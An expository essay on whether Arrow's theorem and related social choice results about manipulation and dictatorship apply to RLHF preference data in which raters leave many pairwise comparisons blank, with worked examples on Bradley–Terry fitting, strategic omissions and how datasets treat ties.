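# Does Pareto Unanimity Force Dictatorship When Raters Leave Comparisons Blank?

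## Pooling preference labels and Arrow's conditions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. These people, called raters, often disagree, so a developer who trains one system on all their judgements has to combine them into a single standard. Social choice theory studies ways to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, concerns a handful of requirements that seem mild, including the Pareto condition, which requires the ranking to respect unanimous preferences. Arrow showed that when there are three or more options, only a dictatorial rule, under which one person's preferences always win, can meet all the requirements.

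Suppose three raters work on five responses to the same prompt, which make ten pairs. The first rater compares four of the pairs, the second three and the third two, with little overlap. Each rater's other comparisons are blank, meaning that the rater gave no preference, for whatever reason. The developer needs one score per response, and those five scores rank all ten pairs, including any that nobody compared. The blanks make it hard to tell whether respecting unanimity pushes the developer towards one rater's ordering, as in Arrow's theorem, and whether one rater's preference counts as unanimous when nobody else compared that pair.

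### From labels to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. Raters then compare responses to prompts, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective also penalises drifting too far from the starting model. RLHF once stood for nearly everything developers did to a language model after its initial training on text, but it is now one part of that work, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

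The number and location of blanks depend on how the developer collects the labels. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a contractor who ranked the responses to a prompt left few gaps among them. But to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so a typical prompt had a full ranking from one contractor and none from the others. Blanks could also arise because OpenAI instructed contractors to skip inputs where the task was very unclear.

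MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has more overlap between raters than most preference datasets. It has four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs of responses, from a pool of 227 raters, so more than 98% of the possible rater-and-pair combinations are still blank. *ResponseRank* keeps only one judgement per pair for training, to imitate ordinary RLHF data. One of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also has a single labeler for most comparisons.

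Developers create some blanks themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's raters could mark how strong a preference was, and the researchers dropped every comparison marked at the weakest setting and included no ties. In the training data, a rater who compared two responses and found them almost equally good therefore looks the same as one who never saw them.

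The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The model's probability that a rater picks a over b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

The probability is one half when the scores are equal and rises towards one as a's lead grows. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The developer fits the scores by minimising the log loss, which for each label is −ln of the model's probability for the rater's actual choice.

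If r(a) = 2 and r(b) = 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a wins. A rater who picks a adds 0.31 to the loss, and a rater who picks b adds 1.31. If two raters pick a and one picks b, the total is 1.94. For these three labels, the loss is lowest, at 1.91, when the difference in scores is ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the probability that a wins exactly two-thirds. A pair without labels adds no term to the loss, but the reward model still ranks it because both responses have scores.

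One can read this fit in two ways. On the first reading, there is a single correct standard, every rater reports it with some noise, and the two-to-one split is a measurement error to average out. The developer is then estimating a quantity, and no rater's preferences override another's. On the second, two raters want one thing and the third wants another. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when raters really disagree in this way, fitting a reward model is a form of preference aggregation, whatever the developer calls it. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, so a developer cannot tell from the loss which one is true, and that seems a good reason to take the second seriously.

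Arrow's theorem is about rules that receive a complete ordering from each person, and a file of comparisons with 98% of the entries missing does not contain complete orderings. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, therefore applies the theorem too quickly. It argues that a reward model fitted to several people's comparisons is an aggregation rule, so it must give up one of the classical conditions, usually without anyone having decided which. That conclusion may well be right for the reward models that developers train today, but it needs an argument that covers incomplete comparisons.

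### Orderings, profiles and pooling rules

A rater's preference relation is the list of all pairs (a, b) such that the rater finds a at least as good as b. The rater strictly prefers a to b if they find a at least as good as b but not the reverse, and is indifferent if they find each at least as good as the other. The relation is transitive if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, a is at least as good as c. It is complete if, for any two options a and b, the rater finds a at least as good as b, b at least as good as a, or both. A relation with both properties is a complete ordering, or a ranking that allows ties.

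Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, assumed both properties of every individual. His chooser "considers in turn all possible pairs of alternatives" and for each pair either prefers one alternative or is indifferent, so no pair can be left blank. His definition of strict preference also relies on completeness, since he took "a is preferred to b" to mean that b is not at least as good as a. This works when orderings are complete. But if a rater leaves a pair blank, neither response is at least as good as the other in the rater's relation, so by Arrow's definition the rater strictly prefers each to the other. The definition in the previous paragraph, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) also uses, avoids this problem.

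A profile is a list of orderings, one for each rater. A pooling rule (Arrow's term was "social welfare function") takes a profile and returns one pooled ranking, which Arrow required to also be complete and transitive. The rule has to cover the preferences raters could have had, not only the ones they have. Three options can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, so three raters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. A pooling rule for this case is in effect a table with 2,197 rows, one for each profile.

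### The four conditions

In their modern form, Arrow's conditions on a pooling rule are these:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a pooled ranking for every possible profile of complete orderings.
- Full unanimity: if every rater strictly prefers a to b, the pooled ranking puts a above b. The literature calls this weak Pareto.
- Independence, short for independence of irrelevant alternatives: the pooled ranking of a and b depends only on how the raters relate a and b.
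- Non-dictatorship: no rater is a dictator, a dictator being a rater whose strict preferences the rule follows in every possible profile.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, and a finite number of raters, no pooling rule meets all four. Put the other way round, any rule that meets the first three has a dictator. (Arrow's 1950 version had no separate unanimity condition. He derived unanimity from independence together with two further requirements: that a response never lose ground by rising in people's orderings, and that no pooled ranking be fixed in advance regardless of what people want.)

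Arrow defended a wide domain because whoever chooses the rule does so before knowing the preferences. That fits RLHF fairly well, since a developer typically chooses a loss function before collecting the labels. Raters also differ enough for the condition to matter. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. These figures do not prove that every profile could occur. If a developer knew that raters' preferences always followed some restricted pattern, a rule might meet the other three conditions on that smaller domain.

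Independence is the condition people most often misread, and Arrow's own illustration has added to the confusion. He imagined a candidate dying after an election, and asked that the result among the survivors not depend on how people had ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this example removes an option while everyone's preferences stay fixed, whereas the condition compares two preference profiles over the same options.

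The Borda count can violate independence even when the set of options stays fixed. With four options, it gives four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. If two raters rank four responses a, b, c, d and a third ranks them c, d, a, b, then a gets 10 points and c gets 8. If the first two raters change to a, c, b, d and the third to c, d, b, a, then a gets 9 points and c gets 10. Two raters still prefer a to c and one still prefers c to a, but the pooled ranking of a and c has flipped because of where the raters placed b and d. Independence forbids this kind of reversal. Whether it should is open to doubt, because the number of responses a rater places between a and c might be rough evidence of how much the rater prefers one to the other. Arrow's framework deliberately discards that evidence because he saw no meaningful way to compare strength of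 preference between people.

### Why the conditions clash

The obvious rule to try is a majority vote on each pair. It respects unanimity, it looks at one pair at a time, and nobody is a dictator. With two options it works, once there is some fixed way to break ties. With three it can fail. Let three raters rank three responses as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
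| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Raters 1 and 3 put a above b, raters 1 and 2 put b above c, and raters 2 and 3 put c above a. Each vote goes two to one, and the majority preferences form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a) is impossible. If these nine labels were the whole dataset, a Bradley–Terry fit would give all three responses the same score, so it would not match the majority preference on any pair.

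Majority voting therefore does not return an ordering for every profile. Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. *Logic and Social Choice Theory* (Endriss, 2011) presents a version of the proof that uses decisive groups. A group of raters is decisive for a over b if the pooled ranking puts a above b whenever all its members do, whatever the other raters think. Full unanimity means that the group of all raters is decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this group, keeping it decisive, until only one rater is left, and that rater is a dictator. For simplicity, the proof assumes that raters have no ties, but it can be adapted to orderings with ties.

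The first step is to show that a group with power over one pair of responses has power over every pair. Suppose the pooled ranking puts a above b whenever every member of group G does and everyone else ranks b above a. Now suppose there are two more responses, c and d, and G's members rank the four c, a, b, d. Everyone outside G ranks c above a, b above d, and b above a, but may rank c and d either way. The pooled ranking puts c above a and b above d by unanimity, and a above b by assumption, so by transitivity it puts c above d. Since the outsiders' ranking of c and d was left open, independence implies that the pooled ranking puts c above d whenever all of G's members do. The argument needs small changes when the two pairs share a response, and UC San Diego's lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011) cover those cases.

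Next, any decisive group G with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose we split G into two smaller groups, G1 and G2, and give everyone the orderings from the Condorcet example: G1 ranks a, b, c; G2 ranks b, c, a; and the rest rank c, a, b. Everyone in G ranks b above c, so the pooled ranking does too. If the pooled ranking puts a above c, then G1 has prevailed on a pair where everyone else disagreed, so by the first step G1 is decisive for every pair. If it doesn't, then c is at least as high as a, and since b is above c, b must be above a. Only G2 ranks b above a, so G2 is decisive by the same step.

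The process starts with all the raters and repeats. Because their number is finite, it ends at one person. With three raters, it takes at most two rounds.

The second step of the proof requires the pooled ranking to be complete, so that "a is not above c" implies "c is at least as high as a". If a rule could leave a and c unranked, this implication would fail, and neither G1 nor G2 would have to be decisive.

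### Who counts as a dictator

In Arrow's sense, a rater is a dictator if, for every pair, the rater's strict preference becomes the pooled preference regardless of everyone else's orderings. Where the dictator is indifferent, the others may decide. Supplying most of the labels does not by itself make a rater a dictator, because dictatorship is a property of the rule over all possible profiles, and we cannot determine it from a single dataset.

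In Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. They may well have shaped the resulting assistant's manners, so anyone concerned about representation has good reason to ask who they were. But producing so many of the labels did not make any of them a dictator. For example, one rater might label every pair in a dataset, including a prompt with just two responses, a and b. That rater picks a, and two occasional raters pick b. If the scores for this prompt are free to fit its own labels, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when b's score exceeds a's by ln 2. The rule then ranks b above a despite the prolific rater's choice, and one such case is enough to show that this rater is not a dictator.

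The same goes for a pair that only one rater has labeled, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons. We can't tell from the data whether the rule would still have followed that rater's label if others had disagreed.

Someone who agrees with every outcome is not necessarily a dictator. The economist Aanund Hylland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that in any one profile a person may simply be on the winning side of every issue, with nothing undemocratic about the procedure. The encyclopedia also describes a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He and that neighbor always form a majority, so the committee follows Zelig's preferences in every profile that can arise. By the letter of the definition he is a dictator, although he only copies someone else.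 This result depends on the restricted range of profiles. Under an unrestricted domain, a dictator has to prevail even when everyone else takes the opposite view, and in that case Zelig would be outvoted.

The threat in Arrow's theorem is serious because a dictatorial rule ignores all the other raters on any pair where one particular rater has a preference. Whether RLHF faces this threat depends on two premises that blanks put in question. The first is that each rater supplies a complete ordering. Endriss describes this as assuming that every individual has the cognitive capacity to rank any two alternatives, but even a rater with that capacity will never see most of the pairs. The second is that the pooled ranking is complete. A reward model produces a complete ranking because it gives every response a number, but a developer could in principle use a rule that leaves some pairs unranked.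 Later theorems relax these premises separately, with different consequences for dictatorship.

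## What Gärdenfors proved in 1976

Peter Gärdenfors's *Manipulation of Social Choice Functions* (1976) is about strategic voting, in which people misreport their preferences to get a better result. The later theorems address a related question, whether respecting unanimity forces a dictatorship. Gärdenfors's voters, who correspond to raters in RLHF, rank every option, though they may rank some as equally good. Their preferences can be incomplete only over sets of options. This matters because Gärdenfors let a vote end with several winners, and a voter who can rank any two options may be unable to rank two sets of them.

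Gärdenfors was responding to a theorem about votes with a single winner. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Feldman (1979), in *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule*, restated the result: leaving aside chance and degenerate cases, a dictatorship is the only single-winner procedure that nobody can manipulate. The theorem therefore derives dictatorship from the requirement that no voter can ever gain by misreporting, not from unanimity.

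Gärdenfors called the requirement of a single winner "a rather restrictive and unnatural assumption". Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, quotes him and supports the point with a simple example in which two voters disagree about which of two options is better. A rule that must pick one winner from their preferences alone has to favour one of the voters or one of the options, while a rule that can declare a tie and leave the final choice to something else can treat both voters and both options equally.

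### Comparing sets of winners

Once a vote can have several winners, we can't say whether a lie pays until we know how the voter compares sets. Brandt and Brill, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, set out Gärdenfors's answer in three cases. A voter finds set X at least as good as a different set Y if one of these holds:

- X is part of Y, and every option in X is at least as good as every option that only Y contains.
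- Y is part of X, and every option that only X contains is at least as good as every option in Y.
- Neither set is part of the other, and every option that only X contains is at least as good as every option that only Y contains.

Take a voter who ranks a above b and b above c. This voter prefers {a} to {a, b}, because the larger set adds something worse, and prefers {a, b} to {b}, because the larger set adds something better. The voter also prefers {a, b} to {a, c}, since both contain a and b is better than c. But the voter can't rank {b} against {a, c}, because a is better than b and c is worse. Three options give seven possible sets of winners, and so 21 pairs of sets. Gärdenfors's ordering ranks 18 of these pairs. The three unranked pairs are {b} and {a, c}, {a, b, c} and {b}, and {a, b, c} and {a, c}.

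Other orderings have more gaps. The economist Jerry Kelly counted X as at least as good as Y only if every option in X is at least as good as every option in Y, which leaves seven of the 21 pairs unranked. That suits a voter who has no idea how someone will pick the final winner from the set. An ordering named after Peter Fishburn leaves five pairs unranked. Gärdenfors justified ignoring the shared options by a principle from decision theory, that someone comparing two prospects can disregard what they have in common. However, Brandt and Brill know of no lottery over the winners that would give a voter exactly Gärdenfors's ordering.

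These gaps differ from a rater's blanks because the voter in the example ranks a, b and c completely and lacks only a way to weigh the chance of a against the risk of c. The gaps also make it easier for a rule to count as non-manipulable. A lie is a manipulation only if the voter strictly prefers the new set, so a lie that changes {b} to {a, c} doesn't count.

Feldman showed how much depends on how voters compare sets. He used a much more permissive comparison, in which one set is better than another if its average utility is higher for at least one assignment of utilities that fits the voter's ranking. If voters have no ties and every option can win alone, a rule that nobody can manipulate in this sense respects unanimity, meaning it never picks an option when every voter prefers the same alternative. But it must also give all the power to one or two people.

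### Why ties matter

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote. Gärdenfors proved that if voters may have ties in their rankings, someone can sometimes manipulate any rule that treats all voters alike (anonymity), treats all options alike (neutrality), and picks the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. Brandt and Brill report that Brandt later proved a stronger version, which uses Kelly's ordering and does not require anonymity or neutrality. They add that its proof depends on voters who strategically break ties.

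One can prove the theorem for three options with these nine voters:

| Voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 2 | a and b tied, then c |
| 2 | b and c tied, then a |
| 2 | c and a tied, then b |
| 1 | a, c, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |
| 1 | b, a, c |

If we replace a with c, c with b, and b with a throughout, we get the same preferences with the voters rearranged. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore treat the three options alike, so all three win.

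If the two voters who tie a and b above c both report a above b, then a beats b by five to four and c by four to three, so a wins alone. Suppose only one of them does so. If c is not among the winners, this voter has gained, because any set made up of a, b or both is better for them than all three options. If c is still among the winners, the other voter can gain by also reporting a above b, because a alone is better for them than any set that contains c. Either way, one of them has a reason to misreport.

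Gärdenfors found rules that nobody can manipulate when voters have strict preferences. Botan and Endriss (2021) credit him with two such rules in *Preserving Condorcet Winners under Strategic Manipulation*, and Brandt and Brill identify them. The omninomination rule returns every option that at least one voter ranks first. The Condorcet rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and every option if there isn't. Neither a single voter nor a group of voters can manipulate either rule by lying.

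When nobody has ties, the Condorcet rule is safe because no voter can help an outcome they prefer by voting differently. A voter who would rather have b win alone than have every option win must rank b first, and so already votes for b against everything else. A voter who would rather have every option win than a alone must rank a last, and so already votes against a every time. A voter who prefers b to the Condorcet winner a already votes for b in that contest. But a voter who ties a and b at the top can still add support to one against the other, which is how the nine-voter example works.

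Omninomination never picks an option that every voter ranks below some other option, and it has no dictator, because each voter's favourite wins alongside everyone else's. So a rule that picks sets of winners can respect unanimity and resist manipulation without a dictator. But omninomination can be indecisive, since nine voters with nine different favourites get nine winners.

### The mistake about unanimity, and the top cycle

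The Condorcet rule has a worse fault. When there is no Condorcet winner it returns everything, including options that every voter ranks below some other. Gärdenfors proposed to remove these dominated options and keep the rest, and claimed that nobody could manipulate the resulting rule either. In 2011 Brandt and Brill refuted the claim with four voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
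|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | d | b | a |
| 2 | c | d | a | b |
| 3 | a | b | c | d |
| 4 | a | b | c | d |

Here a and c tie two to two, b loses to a, and d loses to c, so there is no Condorcet winner. Everyone ranks c above d, so the rule removes d and returns {a, b, c}.

Suppose voter 1 instead reports d, c, a, b. The voters no longer agree that c is better than d, so the rule keeps d. But they now all rank a above b, so the rule removes b. There is still no Condorcet winner, and the result is {a, c, d}. Both results contain a and c, so by Gärdenfors's ordering voter 1 only has to compare d with b. Voter 1 truly prefers d to b, so lying gives voter 1 a better result.

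Blanks would make half of this easier. If a rule counted agreement only among voters who had compared a pair, voter 1 could remove b from the result without reporting anything false. Leaving a and b uncompared would make the preference for a over b unanimous. In this example that wouldn't help voter 1, who can't rank the new result, {a, c}, against {a, b, c}.

Gärdenfors wrote that he had found no rule more decisive than the Condorcet rule that was both non-manipulable and minimally democratic. Brandt and Brill found that the top cycle is such a rule. It returns the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside the set in majority votes. If a, b and c form a majority cycle and each beats d, the Condorcet rule returns all four options, while the top cycle returns only a, b and c.

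But the top cycle doesn't always respect unanimity. In the four-voter example, a ties with d and with c, and b ties with c, so no smaller set beats everything outside it and all four options win, including d, even though everyone prefers c to d. Brandt and Brill left open whether any rule based only on majority margins could exclude dominated options and still resist manipulation in Gärdenfors's sense. Brandt and Lederer have since proved in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* that, under mild conditions, the top cycle is the only rule that resists manipulation in Fishburn's sense and under which every option can win. Resistance in Gärdenfors's sense implies resistance in Fishburn's, so there seems to be little room for such a rule.

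### Raters who leave blanks on purpose

None of these results covers people who leave pairs of single options unranked. Pini, Rossi and colleagues extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to such people in *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*. They proved that with at least two voters and at least three options, a rule has a weak dictator if nobody can manipulate it and every option wins alone in some profile. For a rule that picks winners, a voter is a weak dictator if the winners always include at least one option that the voter ranks nothing above.

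This is less alarming than it sounds, because a version of omninomination that returns everyone's top options makes every voter a weak dictator and shuts nobody out. The theorem also relies on a demanding form of non-manipulability. Whenever a false report changes the result, every winner it adds must be worse than at least one winner under the honest report and better than none of them, and no winner it removes may be worse than any that remain. For a voter who ranks a above b above c, a lie that changes {a, c} to {b} therefore counts as a manipulation, though Gärdenfors's ordering leaves these sets unranked. So does a lie that changes {c} to {b, c} when the voter can't compare b and c, though it is hard to see what that voter has gained.

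*Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences* (Kruger and Terzopoulou, 2020) deals more directly with the labels a rater might submit. In its model, voters report pairwise preferences and may leave pairs out. A voter can mislead by reversing a preference (flipping), inventing one (addition) or withholding one (omission), which leaves a strategic blank.

Suppose a rule gives a response one point each time a rater prefers it to another response, and the response with the most points wins. One rater prefers a to b, and b to both c and d, so a gets one point and b gets two. If the other raters' points leave a and b tied and far ahead of the rest, b wins. But if this rater leaves b's comparisons with c and d blank, b gets no points from this rater and a wins, even though every label the rater submitted is true.

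Kruger and Terzopoulou found a scoring method that prevents this. A response scores zero if the rater prefers it to no other response. Otherwise, it scores one plus the total score of the responses that the rater prefers it to. In the example, the honest labels give a two points and b one. With the blanks, a gets one point and b gets none, so a still leads by one point and the omission achieves nothing. Another method resists addition and flipping together. But among rules that add up points and treat all responses alike, only one resists omission combined with either flipping or addition, and it always declares every response a winner. This holds even if a manipulation counts only when it replaces one sole winner with another that the rater prefers. Kruger and Terzopoulou left open whether rules outside this family could do better.

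Bradley–Terry training is outside the family, but a rater can benefit from a strategic blank there too. Suppose a has won six of its eleven comparisons with each of b, c and d. One of its wins over b comes from a rater who also supplies the only label on b and c and the only one on b and d, both favoring b. If the scores are free to fit the labels, those two extra wins put b on top, about 0.1 ahead of a. If the rater leaves those two pairs blank, a comes out on top, 0.18 ahead of the other three.

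A rater can also abstain entirely. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) considers rules that pick the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. With at least four options and 17 voters, every such rule sometimes gives a voter a better result for abstaining, if the voter judges a set of winners by its best member. If the voter judges by the worst member, 14 voters are enough. By Gärdenfors's ordering of sets, however, no voter with strict preferences gains by abstaining under the Condorcet rule, because abstaining only withdraws votes that were already helping.

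To manipulate the result, a rater needs to know the other labels and have a reason to care about the outcome. A paid contractor who sees a few pairs probably has little of either, but an organised group that rates in volume could have both. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated labelers among the possibilities developers have to plan for. Developers can also accidentally create incentives to misreport. When Anthropic's researchers dropped every comparison marked at the weakest setting, a rater who exaggerated a slight preference had more influence than one who reported it accurately.

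*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a defence that estimates each person's preference parameters separately and takes the median of each parameter across people. If a person's true value for a parameter is positive and the median is negative, no false report from that person can make the median positive. The survey notes a trade-off between removing the incentive to lie and the quality of the final system. The method also needs an estimate for each person, which seems hard to get from someone who has labeled only a few pairs.

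### Random dictatorship

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, conclude that under certain assumptions, ordinary RLHF already gives raters no reason to lie. They connect it to random dictatorship, a procedure that picks one person by lottery, with chances fixed in advance, and does what that person wants. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and then they want it to be accurate. If everyone has the same preferences, the result is the one they all want.

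The connection comes from how a single model fits divided labels. When three raters split two to one, the fitted Bradley–Terry model gives the majority's choice a probability of two-thirds, the same as picking one of the three at random and following their choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version for people whose utilities are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. A model trained on the pooled labels has the same average effect on each person's welfare as drawing a rater for each comparison, with probability equal to their share of its labels, and following that rater's choice. If labels contain no random errors and each rater's share is the same on every comparison, this procedure is a random dictatorship.

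Random dictatorship does not make anyone a dictator in Arrow's sense. With 40 raters who have equal shares, each rater decides one answer in 40 on average, even if the other 39 disagree. Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only procedure with these properties when people may have any preferences over the outcomes, but other procedures also have them in this setting, where preferences are restricted to weighted sums of features.

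Even without blanks, the result applies only if training and deployment involve the same mix of comparisons and the model chooses between responses with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. An optimiser that strongly favours the highest-scoring response would choose the one preferred by a two-thirds majority with a probability closer to one. A procedure that rewards honesty can also serve people badly. If a few people care intensely about something and most have a slight preference the other way, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the welfare that the best compromise would achieve. The researchers found smaller losses in four real datasets, but some of the 2,387 annotators in one dataset did worse than they would have if the model had chosen between responses at random.

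Blanks affect the raters' shares. When each comparison has one rater, as in most of InstructGPT's data, a rater has the whole share on some pairs and none on others. The training is then not a random dictatorship, because whoever labeled a pair settles it. If the labels are noiseless, Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof still covers this arrangement, and raters have no reason to misreport the pairs they label. But the proof assumes that the shares are fixed, and raters who can skip pairs choose where they have a share. In the Bradley–Terry example, a rater changed which response scored highest by skipping two pairs.

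## What a blank comparison can mean

A rater may skip a pair to influence the result, but most blanks have more ordinary causes, and a file of labels rarely records why a comparison was left blank. Theorems about incomplete orderings concern people who have considered two options and still won't rank them, so we need to separate such refusals from other blanks before applying the theorems to preference data.

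Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a first short story. Response a is kinder, and response b is more accurate about the story's faults. A rater's comparison of a and b could be blank for any of these reasons:

- The developer never showed the rater this pair. The rater may have a clear preference that nobody asked about.
- The rater found the two responses equally good, which is indifference.
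- The rater understood both responses but could not weigh kindness against accuracy. Neither seemed better, and they did not seem equally good either. This is incomparability.
- The rater lacked the knowledge to judge, perhaps because the story is in a language they read badly.
- The rater was tired, or disliked both responses, and skipped the pair.

A rater who is indifferent between two responses finds each at least as good as the other, while a rater who finds them incomparable finds neither at least as good as the other. Indifference and incomparability are both facts about the rater's preference relation. If the rater left the comparison blank because they never saw the pair, didn't know enough or were tired, we can't infer anything about that relation from the blank, and it might rank the two responses either way. Most MultiPref raters saw only a small fraction of the pairs, so the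 dataset's many blanks are not evidence that its raters have incomplete orderings.

Although a pooling rule that receives only labels can't distinguish these cases, a theorem about incomplete orderings often doesn't apply directly to the labels, because an incomplete ordering has to be transitive and a set of labels often isn't. If a rater labels a above b and b above c but never sees a and c together, someone has to add the missing preference for a over c before the theorem applies. The theorem's conditions may also be less appealing when blanks have a cause other than incomparability. Leaving a and b unranked seems to respect a rater who finds them incomparable, but it doesn't reflect the preference of a rater who has one and was never asked.

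### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability can both leave a rater unwilling to choose, but a follow-up question can distinguish them. Suppose the developer fixes a clumsy sentence in the kind response a, and the rater prefers the new version, a+, to a. If the rater was indifferent between a and b, they should prefer a+ to b, because a+ is better than something exactly as good as b. If they don't, the blank did not mean indifference. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

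The reasoning relies on transitivity. Suppose the rater prefers a+ to a and finds a and b equally good, but doesn't prefer a+ to b. Since a+ is at least as good as a, and a is at least as good as b, a+ is at least as good as b. The rater doesn't prefer a+ to b, so b must also be at least as good as a+. But a is at least as good as b, so a is at least as good as a+, which contradicts the rater's preference for a+ over a.

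The test can rule out indifference, but it can't establish incomparability. A rater who doesn't know which response is more accurate will probably stay undecided after the repair. To check for that, the developer could supply the missing information, such as a translation of the story, and see whether a preference appears. A rater who left the comparison blank because they were tired might answer it the next morning. A repaired sentence is also harder to notice when the two texts are very different than when they are otherwise identical, so a rater who ignores small differences could fail the test without finding anything incomparable. And the test needs two more labels from the same rater, one for a+ against a and one for a+ against b, which are hard to get when most raters see each pair at most once.

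Another difference is that indifference in an ordering is transitive, while incomparability need not be. If a and b are equally good, and b and c are equally good, then a and c are equally good. But in the case of the same three responses, the rater can't rank a+ against b or b against a, yet ranks a+ above a. Recording both blanks as ties would imply that a+ and a are equally good, which contradicts the rater's label.

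### What raters may answer, and what developers do with it

Some early work already let raters distinguish a tie from being unable to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractors could choose a clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out comparisons marked "can't tell".

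"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes the omitted pairs as incomparable, but its instructions to contractors suggest a different meaning. Contractors were to click "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, and to do so as little as possible. In one task, they were told to expect many such answers because a pendulum would be off the side of the screen, so those blanks would reflect missing information. The instructions also ranked the criteria, which removed many occasions for real incomparability. For a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and height mattered only if the two clips were roughly tied on movement.

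Recording a blank as a tie affects a reward model differently from omitting the pair. A tie counted as half a vote for each option adds 0.81 to the Bradley–Terry loss if a's score is 1 ahead of b's and 0.69 if the scores are equal, so it pulls the scores together. An omitted pair has no such effect because it adds nothing to the loss.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has no tie option. More than 6,400 raters produced 40,476 comparisons by choosing among three strengths of preference in each direction or "neither response is valid" (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The guide tells raters who consider two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one. If three raters all see a tie, their scores therefore look the same as a unanimous slight preference for the shorter response.

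The guide also has raters outside the coding group flag tasks that need programming skills instead of rating them, and all raters do the same for questions about events after July 2024. Raters decide preferences by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. A rater who finds the kind response and the accurate one about equally helpful is therefore instructed to favour the accurate one, so the resulting label reflects NVIDIA's priorities at least as much as the rater's.

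The researchers then clean the labels. Each comparison has three to five raters. If any rater chooses "neither response is valid", the researchers discard the comparison, including the other raters' preferences. Otherwise, they keep the three scores that agree most. If those scores differ by more than two points, they discard the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something. If not, they average the three scores and round to a whole number. They don't train the reward model on comparisons with a rounded average of zero.

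After these steps, the three remaining raters agree on the winner in every comparison that reaches the reward model. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so three scores within two points of one another can favor different responses only if each is −1 or 1. A mix of those scores averages a third of a point in one direction and rounds to zero, so the comparison is excluded. Sometimes the cleaning creates this agreement. If five raters give scores of −1, −1, 2, 2 and 3, the cleaning removes the two who preferred the first response, and the comparison enters training as a clear preference for the second.

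Other datasets include ties, which researchers then delete. About 26% of the MultiPref labels that *ResponseRank* draws on are ties, which it ignores in both training and evaluation. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also excludes ties. The deleted ties then look like comparisons that nobody made, as do the weakest preferences in Anthropic's data. The loss can be larger when an AI judge does the rating. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) made 3,600 comparisons between answers to legal questions, discarded the ties and kept 1,220. When the documents supplied with a question didn't contain the answer, their rule compared responses only on whether they declined to answer, so two refusals tied regardless of how well they were written.

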